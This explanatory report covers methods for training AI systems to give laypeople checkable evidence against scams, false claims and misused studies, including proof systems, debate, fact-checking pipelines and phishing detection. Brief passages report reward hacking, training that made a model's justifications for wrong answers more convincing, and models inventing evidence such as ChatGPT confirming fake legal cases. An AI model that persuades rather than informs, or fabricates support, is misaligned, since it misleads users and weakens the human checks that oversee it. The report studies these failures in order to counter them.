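# Training AI systems to explain why something is untrustworthy in terms laypeople can check

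## What it means to give a layperson a reason they can check

People increasingly ask AI systems whether an email is a scam, a program is malicious, a photograph is genuine or a claim is true. This report calls the thing being judged the artifact and the system's conclusion about it the verdict. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text and will readily explain any verdict they give. But an explanation is of little use to people who have to take it on trust, as they would the verdict. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train models to give evidence that a layperson can test, and for ways to find out whether people do test it. They draw on the theory of computation, explainable AI and experiments with people who receive advice from machines.

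Suppose the owner of a small website gets an email that appears to come from ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The email warns that the owner's domain is about to expire and includes a link to verify the account and pay a renewal fee. The sender's address ends in icann-support.org. The owner asks a language model whether the email is genuine.

The model might answer only that the email is fraudulent, which gives the owner no reason to believe the answer except the model's reputation.

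A model might add a rationale to its label. In *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025), language models sorted emails by the attacker's aim. One model justified its label by noting that the email asked the recipient to click a link and verify an account, "a common tactic used in phishing attempts". This is true and sounds expert, but banks and shops also send genuine requests of this kind, so the recipient can agree with all of it and still be hardly any closer to knowing whether this email is phishing.

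A better answer would be that ICANN never writes from icann-support.org and does not collect fees from domain owners. The owner can check this by typing in the address of ICANN's website, where ICANN warns that its genuine messages do not come from that domain and that owners pay the registrar, the company that handles their registration. For owners who want to check further, Bellingcat's *ICANN Lookup*, an entry in the investigative group's guide to online tools, describes a free public service that may show when someone created a domain, and sometimes who created it. This is checkable evidence, meaning a reader can test its truth and relevance without expert knowledge or trust in the system that supplied it.

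Without special training, models sometimes give reasons that a layperson can check. In *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025), a model flagged a fake Facebook page partly because the domain did not match the page's title. Experts rated 90% of a sample of its explanations correct and sufficient, 8% partly correct or vague, and about 2% wrong or invented. In one explanation, the model claimed that a page asked for credit card details when it did not. Anyone could have caught that error by looking at the page, but because experts did the rating, the study does not show whether lay readers would have looked.

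### Faithful explanations and checkable ones

Researchers in explainable AI call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be faithful without helping anyone find out whether the answer is right, and vice versa.

Faithful explanations are hard to get from language models at all. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that a model asked to explain an answer just runs again, predicting the sort of text that usually follows such a request. It doesn't use any record of the computation that produced the answer. Sarkar gives the example of two New York lawyers who filed a brief full of invented cases. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in two legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyers could have checked this reply by searching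 either database, which would have shown it was false, but they made the mistake of relying on ChatGPT's own answer instead.

An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, can still help a reader check that answer. If a model flags the ICANN email because of a statistical quirk in its wording and only afterward produces the fact about the sender's domain, that fact is still equally good evidence. A full list of the weights in a large linear model is completely faithful, but no reader could use it to check an answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call the goal "verifiability without transparency", meaning that a person decides whether to accept a claim by checking its support or its consequences, without seeing inside the model. Faithfulness still matters to engineers who want to debug a model or predict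 where it will fail next, but the website's owner wants to know only about this one email.

### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023) make the general case for checkability in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. They use this to explain why, in most experiments, explanations failed to help people decide when to follow AI advice, contrary to designers' expectations. Their standard for success is complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone.

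In their main example, a person has to say whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit, and an AI system recommends yes or no. Unless the person solves the maze, they can only trust the recommendation blindly or ignore it, and neither approach makes the two together do better than the better of them would alone. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. They can then confirm correct paths quickly and concentrate on the mazes the system got wrong.

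Explanations that show whether an answer is right can help a person even when the system is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, working with a system that is right only 10% of the time. The system's explanations always show whether its answer is right, so the person accepts the right answers and classifies the other images alone. The expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

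The structure is familiar from computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of supporting information that a computer can check quickly however long it took to find. Take the question whether one can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take an exponentially long search, but checking a proposed one takes a single look at each link. The path drawn through the maze plays the part of the colouring. (Mazes are much easier for computers than three-colouring; the comparison concerns the gap between finding and checking.)

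Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, they judged that the explanation did not allow verification, and the human-AI pair did not achieve complementary performance, which means outperforming both the person and the AI alone. Most of these explanations showed which features had influenced the model's prediction, in tasks such as predicting income or reoffending. In five results, the explanation allowed verification and the pair achieved complementary performance. The tasks were quiz questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive help. In the other three, the pair achieved complementary performance without verification, but it had also done so with only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score.

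This pattern is very clean, perhaps cleaner than the evidence warrants. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and some of the calls were close. For example, they decided that a written rationale for questions about a long document did not allow it, but an interactive rationale for long-form questions did. We also cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task using five positive results, nearly all on questions with a findable answer.

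Newer experiments with language models are consistent with at least the negative half. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations made people accept answers more often, whether or not the answers were right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with an explanation and 40.0% without one.

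In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) dispute that explanations are useful only when they let people verify an answer. They argue that verifiability and usefulness match only when the explanation itself reveals the fact in question. For example, a notice that the model is often unreliable doesn't let people verify the case at hand, but it may lead them to make better use of their own knowledge. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, which Fok and Weld's table lists among the failures. They found that highlighting the influential words raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points over the same task without highlights. But highlighting random words raised it by seven, so most of the gain can hardly have come from what the highlights conveyed. Doing better than with no explanation is also a lower bar than outperforming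 both the person and the machine. Guo and colleagues themselves cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

The objection seems right in theory, but it is weaker for lay readers of a verdict. They often have little private knowledge for an explanation to draw on, so they depend on the explanation to reveal the fact.

Fok and Weld's larger concession is that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, and that verification comes in degrees. They conjecture that drawing 90% of the path through the maze would still help, because it makes checking easier. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit would hardly help, since the reader would still have to find the other two. A reader cannot check a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend when it is made, because the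 outcome is still in the future.

### One flaw can condemn, one check cannot clear

Even in the original maze, a legal path proves that the maze has a solution, but an illegal path doesn't prove that it has none, because another path may be legal. Verdicts on artifacts are asymmetric in the same way. Someone can show that a program is untrustworthy by pointing to one function that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. Showing that the program is trustworthy requires ruling out such a function anywhere in it, so pointing to one harmless function isn't enough.

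Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule with J requirements on speakers and rooms is free of conflicts. If the schedule contains a conflict, checking one requirement at random exposes it with probability at least 1/J. With 50 requirements and one conflict, a single random check misses the conflict 98% of the time. A model that has found the conflict can name the room and the hour, so the organiser can confirm it by checking only that part of the schedule.

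Similarly, the email could still have been phishing if the sender's domain had matched the link's. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a study of language models that screen email, includes 73 phishing messages in which the attacker registered a domain and used it for both the sender's address and the link.

But a flaw has to matter to the verdict. In the benchmark used by the same study, 98.4% of legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain, but links to other domains are routine in ordinary mail. "The link leads to a different domain from the sender's" may therefore be true and easy to confirm, but nearly worthless as evidence. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an everyday example. Someone choosing a holiday is told that they can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. That objection holds until someone points out that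 expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Evidence against an artifact therefore has to include a reason why the fact supports the verdict, and the reader has to be able to test that reason too. In the ICANN case, ICANN's own statement about how it writes and what it charges provides that reason.

A failed check is also limited in what it shows. If the owner looks up the model's reason and finds it false, the email may still be a scam that the model flagged for the wrong reason. The owner can no longer rely on that reason and knows no more about the email than before the model gave it.

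### Completeness and soundness

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) supplied the vocabulary for the theory behind checkable reasons. It describes an exchange between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier who can do only a modest amount of work. The exchange must meet three requirements: the prover can prove true statements (completeness), no prover can prove false ones (soundness), and checking is quick however long the proof took to find.

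In symbols, let x be an artifact, and let f(x) = 1 if it is untrustworthy and 0 if it is not. A prover p looks at x and produces evidence p(x). The verifier v looks at the artifact and the evidence and returns 1 to accept the charge or 0 to refuse it. In the form that Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, use, the two properties are:

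- Completeness: ∃p ∀x: v(x, p(x)) = f(x). Some prover leads the verifier to the right answer on every artifact.
- Soundness: ∀p ∀x: v(x, p(x)) = 1 ⇒ f(x) = 1. Whatever the prover, the verifier accepts the charge only when it is true.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier who rejects every charge is sound. It is harder to achieve soundness and completeness together, and to stay sound against every possible prover, including the most skilful liar.

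People make mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues replace certainty with two error levels. A review meets their standard if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. These levels roughly match two failures that experimenters measure in users: over-reliance, which is accepting a system's conclusion when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. The match is only rough because experiments measure over-reliance on the system the participants use, while δ has to hold against any system that might try to deceive them. Fok and Weld add that it is unfair to judge a single decision by its outcome. Someone who is right 60% of the time is not foolish to defer to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system turns out to be wrong.

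Goldwasser and colleagues note that their definition favours the "yes-instances", because the prover need not convince the verifier that a false statement is false. If the statement to be proved is that an artifact is untrustworthy, a model that gives no reason to distrust the artifact has not proved it safe.

Their paper also shows how a weak verifier can check a strong prover's claim. In one protocol, the verifier prepares n numbers, each in one of two ways chosen by a secret coin toss, and asks the prover which way each was made. If the claim is true, the prover can tell the two kinds apart. If it is false, the two kinds look exactly alike, so the prover has to guess all n tosses and succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With twenty numbers, a cheating prover has less than a one in a million chance of success.

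### From proofs to training

A proof system of that sort has fixed rules that somebody designed. To get comparable behaviour from a language model, developers train it, usually with reinforcement learning. The model produces several attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Over many rounds, the model can learn to do things that nobody demonstrated to it. Irving and colleagues compare this to NP because the trainer only needs to recognise a good answer, not produce one. If the trainer cannot recognise a good answer, the method on its own has no basis for scoring attempts.

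The score is the reward, and the model learns whatever raises it. The obvious way to train for checkable evidence is to reward the model when a reader who sees the evidence judges the artifact correctly. Rewarding it whenever the reader agrees with it would train it to persuade instead. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting errors in how it is computed instead of doing the task better. Something similar may happen without anyone intending it. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed one model through its training on grade-school mathematics, looking at wrong answers that had fooled raters who saw only the answer. The model's written justifications led raters to the right judgement in 72% of these cases before a stage of training on preferred answers (a relative of reinforcement learning), and in 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect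 that the training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so hid the signs of error.

Scoring takes more judgements than people can supply, so developers often have a second model read the artifact and the evidence and return a decision or a score in place of a person. The judge's biases then become part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that model judges favour answers based on their position, their length and whether the judge wrote them. A model judge may also respond to evidence differently from the readers it stands in for. Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters and compared them with 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics answers. Written justifications raised the accuracy of models judging without extra reasoning from 55% to 85%, while the students' accuracy fell from 84% to 81%. The study is small, but a developer who looked only at the model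 judges would have concluded that the justifications helped.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues combined the two lines of work by proposing to train two models to argue against each other before a human judge. They hypothesised that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In theory, such a debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle problems well beyond NP, up to a class called PSPACE that includes perfect play in any board game of reasonable length. Three years later Anil and colleagues used neural networks as the prover and verifier and trained them together. The verifier learns to minimise −log p(y | x, z) and the prover −log p(y′ | x, z), where y is the correct answer and y′ is the answer the prover has to defend, correct or not. Here p is the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer after seeing the input x and the prover's message z.

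In one experiment, a verifier network had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign after receiving a message from a prover network. Nobody told the networks how to communicate, but the prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that location. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it could find, and the verifier checked the patch and answered no.

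## Finding checkable evidence against factual and scientific claims

A social media post says that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 and links to a 2005 laboratory study as proof. A language model may well answer that this is false, but to give the reader something to check, it has to split the post into claims and compare each with a source. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to work this way. It splits a sentence into single claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations, reasons from them and then rates the claims and the sentence. A lay reader also needs a statement of what would change the verdict. Ordinary software can confirm part of the work at each step, but someone has to judge the rest.

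### Splitting the text into claims

The first step is to split a text into separate claims, because a misleading text can be mostly right. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for answering financial questions, points out that checking a whole answer at once can miss an unsupported figure when the evidence supports the rest. SAFE, one of the systems that *CREDENCE* (2026) surveys, breaks a long answer into small facts and looks up each one on Google.

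*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out requirements for splitting a text into claims. Each claim must be faithful to the original. If the original says that the Fed raised interest rates by 0.25% in March, a claim can leave out the amount but can't change it to 0.5%. Each claim must also make sense alone, which rules out "They acquired the company in 2022", and together the claims must cover every verifiable fact in the original.

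A program can check that every name and number in the original appears in one of the claims, but not that the claims preserve its meaning. The same paper gives "James was born. 1998 exists." as a bad split of "James was born in 1998". The split keeps the name and the number, and both claims are trivially true, but it loses the year James was born.

Over-splitting can also do this kind of damage less noticeably. As a remedy, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests checking each small fact a second time with the full claim in view. It also finds that forcing every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into pieces too vague to check, while letting the number of facts vary with the claim avoids the worst of these losses.

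Some sentences have no single clear reading, and a system that silently picks one may refute something the writer never meant. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), earlier methods either ignored ambiguity or treated it as always resolvable. Claimify, the system the paper introduces, allows for ambiguity that it cannot resolve.

### Sources, quotations and links

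Once it has the claims, the system looks for sources. Software can confirm that a page exists and save a copy, but it can't confirm that the source is reliable. Readers can judge that better by leaving the page to see what others say about the source. Software also can't confirm that the search found the passages that matter. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) asked GPT-4 to pick the relevant passages from a numbered list for each of 100 political claims. On average, it found 75% of the passages that human annotators had picked, but only 40% of its picks matched theirs.

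If the model has to quote its source word for word, a program can search the page for each quotation and discard any it doesn't find. This check takes little computation and rules out invented quotations, but not misleading ones. The 2005 study contains the words "chloroquine reduced the infection by 50%", so that quotation would pass. But according to the same passage, the researchers had infected Vero E6 cells, a line of cells grown in laboratories, so the result did not come from patients. A system can make this easier to notice by showing the sentences around the quotation, but someone still has to read them.

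The model then links each quotation to the relevant claim and labels it as evidence for or against that claim. A program can confirm that every claim has a citation and that every citation leads to a real passage, but checking whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it requires understanding what both mean.

The last step is for the model to state what would change its verdict. For the hydroxychloroquine post, this could be a large randomised trial finding that patients recovered faster on the drug. The reader can then search for such a trial without relying on any source the model chose. No program can confirm that the model has given the right condition, but a verdict with no such condition should make the reader suspicious.

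Jain and colleagues tested their model on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users. The model rated each sentence 50 times. The researchers took the most common rating as its verdict and the share of ratings that agreed with it as its confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people working without its help were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, the model was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Showing people the model's search results and quotations without its reasoning helped them do better still on these sentences. All these figures measure only the verdicts, so a correct verdict counts even if the quotation behind it was poor.

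### Testing the links by hiding a citation

Xing and colleagues tested the links themselves, using claims from PolitiHop, a collection of political claims with numbered evidence passages. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar every time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 each received the claims with the correct verdicts and wrote explanations that cited the passages by number. They did this once with passages that people had selected and once with passages that the model had selected.

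The researchers then chose one passage at random for each explanation and deleted the citations to it. An annotator saw the passage, such as the one stating that Facebook does not donate according to shares, and had to mark the one or more sentences in the explanation that should cite it. Sixty-eight screened crowd workers took part, five per claim.

Let C be the set of sentences that originally cited the passage and P the set that the annotator marked. Then

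- precision = |P ∩ C| / |P|
- recall = |P ∩ C| / |C|
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If two sentences cited the passage and the annotator marked one of them plus one other, all three scores are 0.5.

GPT-4 had the best average F1, 0.74 (standard deviation 0.31), when it used passages it had selected itself. It scored 0.63 with passages selected by people. LLaMA 2 scored 0.49 in both conditions.

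People checked only one passage per explanation, so Xing and colleagues also used language models as annotators and hid every passage's citations in turn. Of the models they tried, GPT-4 agreed best with the human annotators. It judged that 31% of its own explanations cited their sources accurately throughout (an F1 of at least 0.6) when people had selected the passages, against 9% when GPT-4 had selected them. The 31% is uncertain, since it rises to 66% with GPT-3.5 as the annotator. The models are also several generations old.

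The study's design remains more useful than its numerical results, because the annotators do roughly what a reader has to do when following a citation. A low score could mean that the model cited the wrong passage, or that the passage supports several sentences of which the model cited only one. A perfect score would not show whether the passage is true.

### An arithmetic check: the GRIM test

Some claims can be checked without any other source. The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised for psychology papers, needs only a mean and the number of answers behind it. (The name stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".)

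Say a paper reports that 28 people answered a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and that their mean answer was 5.19. The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. If they add up to 145, the mean is 145/28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18. If they add up to 146, the mean is 146/28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21. No whole number lies between 145 and 146, so the reported mean is impossible.

In general, a mean m reported to two decimal places from N whole-number answers is possible only if some whole number S satisfies

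m − 0.005 ≤ S/N ≤ m + 0.005.

Here S would have to lie between 145.18 and 145.46. A program can do this calculation with certainty, and a reader can repeat it on a phone.

The test does not apply if the answers can be fractions, as with weights or reaction times. For means with two decimal places, it cannot detect errors once N reaches 100, because the possible means are then at most 0.01 apart and any reported value is possible. It can also wrongly flag a correct mean if the paper leaves out a detail. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the mean could be 140/27, which rounds to 5.19. If each person's score was the average of three questions, there were 84 answers, and 436/84 also rounds to 5.19. A model that reports the flaw should state that it assumed 28 people, whole numbers and one question each. The reader can check all three against the paper's description of its method.

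A genuine failure shows only that the mean and the sample size don't fit together, which may be due to a typing error. A pass shows less, because made-up decimals can pass by chance. With 28 answers, 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so made-up decimals would pass about 28% of the time.

### Faults that are not false statements

A text's conclusion can fail to follow even when every sentence is true and every quotation is genuine. The philosopher Douglas Walton analyzed such faults using argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments of that kind.

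In an argument from expert opinion, an expert E asserts A, and the arguer concludes that A is true. *Expert Authority and Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010) lists Walton's six questions for evaluating such an argument. How credible is E as an expert? Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? What did E say that implies A? Is E personally reliable? Do other experts agree? Does E have evidence? Asking any of these questions suspends the argument until someone answers it.

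Many of these questions suit lay readers. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who says that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr Smith says it is unnecessary in May. You can ask what Dr Smith's exact words were, and whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, without knowing any dermatology. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) recommends asking such questions over deciding whether to trust the expert. It adds that one of the most common faults in everyday appeals to expertise is never naming the expert, which anyone can spot.

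Walton also borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that affects how a system should word its verdict. A rebutter is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutter is a reason to think the evidence given for a claim doesn't support it. If an object looks red and you learn that a red light is shining on it, you have lost your reason for thinking it red, but it may still be red. Likewise, sunscreen may still be unnecessary in May even if Dr Smith turns out to be a dentist. The system should therefore say that the argument gives no good reason to believe the claim, rather than that the claim is false.

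Models are only moderately good at asking critical questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected about 5,000 questions on 220 passages from debates and online discussions, and had fact-checkers and journalists label them as useful, unhelpful or invalid. They matched new questions from 11 models against this collection. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced useful questions just under 57% of the time. This probably understates its ability, because a question that matched nothing counted as not useful. Many of its questions followed one template, asking what evidence supported a given claim. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the system that won a competition on this task. The system gives a model the question templates for the argumentation schemes in the passage, then prompts it to act as a "very strict" judge and select the best three questions.

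Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, suspected that fallacy detectors recognise an argument's scheme without judging whether the argument fails its critical questions. Citing a talk-show host on the climate is a fallacy, but citing a climatologist is not, although the two arguments look alike. The usual test sets contain almost no valid arguments that resemble fallacies in this way. Annotators found three among 183 supposedly valid examples. Singh and colleagues therefore generated hundreds of them, and human annotators confirmed 67 of a sample of 72 as valid.

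Singh and colleagues trained a detector on comments about news articles. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the ordinary valid comments and 58.9% of the new arguments. The error rate rose from 24.1% to 37.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 53.9% to 66.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. As a control, the researchers also wrote careful arguments on the same topics using other schemes. The trained detector labelled these with the fallacy matching their scheme 85.9% of the time, so it was responding to the scheme rather than to some general oddity of machine-written text.

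The results for the Claude models depend heavily on the prompt. When asked only whether an argument was fallacious, and not for the type of fallacy, both models flagged the new arguments less often than the ordinary ones. They also answered without reasoning step by step, and *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models classify fallacies better. Still, a bare label such as "appeal to authority" seems a poor explanation for a lay reader. It would be better to give the critical question and say where to look for the answer, so that a reader who looks up the climatologist can find out that the accusation was wrong.

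### Reconstructing the fallacy in a misused study

The hydroxychloroquine post relies on an argument with its worst parts left out. In the paper *Missci*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) asked models to state those missing parts. Their dataset, also called Missci, contains 184 arguments that misrepresent a biomedical study, which they reconstructed from articles by HealthFeedback, a fact-checking organisation that works with scientists.

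Each argument has a false claim c and an accurate premise p₀, which the study supports. Because p₀ alone does not support c, the argument also needs one or more fallacious premises p₁, …, pₙ, which together with p₀ support c. Each fallacious premise covers a gap in the reasoning that a reader can see only with some further fact from the study.

For hydroxychloroquine, p₀ is that chloroquine reduced infection with the coronavirus. The study used cell cultures, so the claim follows only if the results carry over to people because the human body consists of cells, which is a fallacy of composition. The study also concerned SARS-CoV-1, the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, so the claim follows only if two different viruses are equivalent. Once someone writes these assumptions down, a layperson can see what is wrong with the first and can confirm in the study that the argument depends on it.

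GPT-4 named the right type for at least one fallacy in 57% of the arguments, compared with 26% for random guessing. In a human evaluation, 87% of the premises it wrote under the better of two prompts plausibly filled the gap in the argument, but the fallacy label also fit in only about 50% of cases. People find the task hard too. A single annotator found 72.5% of the gaps on average.

In Missci, the facts that exposed each gap came from the fact-checkers' own plain summaries, which made the task easier. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a follow-up, MissciPlus, that replaced the summaries with passages from the studies. With the same prompt, the share of arguments in which GPT-4 Turbo found at least one of the annotated fallacies fell from 62% to 45%.

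The passages also misled models into accepting the claims. Specialised fact-checking models rated 37% to 56% of the false claims as supported. GPT-4 called 3.6% of them true when given no evidence and 27.4% when given the relevant passages. Asking models which fallacies a claim involved did not solve the problem, because in preliminary tests they found fallacies in 78% to 99% of true claims.

Newer models still have part of this problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three of them the 84 false claims in the MissciPlus test set. The table shows how often each model called the claims incorrect, in per cent.

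| Model | No study | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 32.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 39.7 | 73.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 19.8 | 44.6 |

All three models did best without the study. They may have remembered published fact-checks of the same claims, in which case the first column overstates their ability. The middle column probably understates it, because GPT-5 answered "not enough information" 47% of the time, which is a defensible reply when a study fails to support a claim. But even with detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 called 39% of the false claims correct after reading the full study. Retrieving the cited source can evidently make a verdict worse unless the model also examines the claim's reasoning from the source to its conclusion. The test contained no true claims, so a model that called everything incorrect would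 have scored 100%.

When the models reached the right verdict, their reasons were mostly sound. Ghafoor and colleagues broke the explanations into separate lines of reasoning, one for each fallacy. Only 19% of GPT-5's matched the human experts' reasoning, but about 82% either matched it or were judged to be grounded in the study, relevant and sufficient. The latter figure was 87% for Claude Opus 4.7. No lay readers took part. The same three models judged relevance and sufficiency, and one of the researchers, who knew which model had written what, made the final decisions on grounding.

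### Verdicts as graphs that a reader can contest

Another approach is to show readers the whole argument so they can dispute any part of it. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and rates the strength of each. A fixed formula then computes the verdict. Readers can object that an argument is false or irrelevant, or that its rating is wrong.

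*MArgE* (2025), which extends the method to several models working together, formally defines the graph as a quadruple ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩. A is the set of arguments, R⁻ records which arguments attack which, R⁺ records which support which, and τ gives each argument a starting strength between 0 and 1. The system applies the formula from the outermost arguments in towards the claim, and calls the claim true if its final strength is at least 0.5.

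One such formula, DF-QuAD, combines the strengths a₁, a₂, … of a claim's attackers into a single strength a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, and does the same for its supporters to get s. If a is at least s, the claim's starting strength t becomes t − t(a − s). Otherwise it becomes t + (1 − t)(s − a).

Suppose the hydroxychloroquine claim starts with a strength of 0.5, and the model gives the supporting laboratory result a strength of 0.8. It gives the objection that the study used only cells a strength of 0.7, and the objection that it used a different virus 0.6. The combined strength of the objections is a = 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88, so the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.8) = 0.46 and the verdict is "false". If a reader decides that the two viruses are similar enough and deletes that objection, a falls to 0.7, the claim rises to 0.55 and the verdict becomes "true".

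The reader can see exactly why the verdict changed, which an ordinary written explanation doesn't show. But the verdict was close only because of the strengths the model assigned, and a layperson has no obvious way to tell whether an objection's strength should be 0.6 or 0.9. The reader can also delete a sound objection as easily as a bad one. The arguments are easier to check than the numbers, particularly if each argument comes with a quotation.

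The graphs do not reliably make verdicts more accurate. On one set of claims, using a one-layer graph instead of asking the model directly raised Mixtral's score from 77% to 81% but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 78% to 73%.

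## Finding checkable evidence against messages, software and images

A reader can compare a factual claim with the study behind it, but an email, a program or a photograph usually comes without a source. A model that judges one untrustworthy therefore has to give the reader something else to compare it with. This can be the organisation's real address for an email, the result of running the code for a program, or an earlier copy for a photograph. Models also invent evidence that looks testable, such as the transcript of a crash that never happened or a description of a crooked shadow that isn't in the picture.

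### The sender's address

Liu, Teoh and colleagues (*PiMRef*, 2025) built a phishing detector around the kind of evidence that exposed the ICANN email. They point out that even a fluent phishing email has to make claims that outside facts contradict, and its claim about who sent it is one of the easiest to check.

PiMRef identifies who the sender claims to be and looks up the official email domains for each claimed identity. It also searches the email for an instruction, such as to click a link or reply. If the email contains an instruction and the sender's domain is not one of the official domains, PiMRef raises an alert that gives the mismatch as the reason. For one fake invitation, the reason was that the sender claimed to be ACM CCS, a computer security conference, but the address ended in ccs.xyz.

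As with the ICANN email, a reader can check the sender's domain against the organisation's own website, but the comparison takes some care. One of the test emails came from sme.orb instead of sme.org. A genuine login alert came from mail.notion.so, which looks odd, but the end of the domain (notion.so) shows that it belongs to the software company Notion. An explanation for lay readers should therefore put the official domain next to the sender's and point out the letters that matter.

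PiMRef can find a real mismatch in a legitimate email. It flagged an invitation to a careers talk at Shanghai University because the sender had used a personal account, and a notice from a real conference because it came from a Gmail address. Anyone who checked these alerts would have found the stated reason correct. PiMRef wrongly flagged 1.2% of one set of genuine emails. This rose to 13.8% when the researchers dropped the requirement that a flagged email contain an instruction, presumably in part because honest people often write from unexpected addresses.

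An email from the right domain can still be fraudulent, since a criminal may have taken over a colleague's account. A notice that an email "passed authentication" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because authentication stops criminals from forging a bank's domain, but emails from a domain they register themselves will also pass. In one public collection of phishing emails, Liu and colleagues found that only 10% forged the sender's address.

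### Asking through another channel

When the address doesn't show whether an email is genuine, the recipient can ask the supposed sender, using contact details from somewhere other than the email, such as the phone number on a bank card or a colleague's number the recipient has already saved. This also works against emails from stolen accounts and phone calls in a cloned voice, provided the criminal doesn't also control the second channel. It can still raise a false alarm if the person who answers doesn't know what another department has sent.

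Replying to an email is not a reliable way to check it, because the reply goes to whoever wrote it. Liu and colleagues replied to phishing emails they had attracted to a decoy address, posing as cautious recipients who wanted more detail. They got no response to 56% of their replies, and the senders' domains did not accept the other 44%. The lack of an answer is a slight reason for suspicion, but a friendly answer would not have made the emails more trustworthy.

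Recipients can check some of a message's claims from memory. Liu and colleagues mention notices about parcels that don't exist and bills for services the recipient never subscribed to. A detector would need access to the recipient's orders and accounts to refute these claims. The recipient usually already knows whether they are true, so the model only has to identify which claim to check.

### Spelling, tone and urgency

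People used to look for bad spelling, and a name like "Paypall" is still a good reason to distrust an email. But language models have made clean, personal writing easy to produce, so good grammar is now almost no evidence that an email is genuine. *SoK*, a review of machine-written phishing (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), cites industry reports that 82.6% of analysed phishing emails showed signs of AI use. It also cites click-through rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled campaigns, compared with roughly 12% for traditional ones. Better targeting may account for much of that difference, so it doesn't measure the effect of fluency alone.

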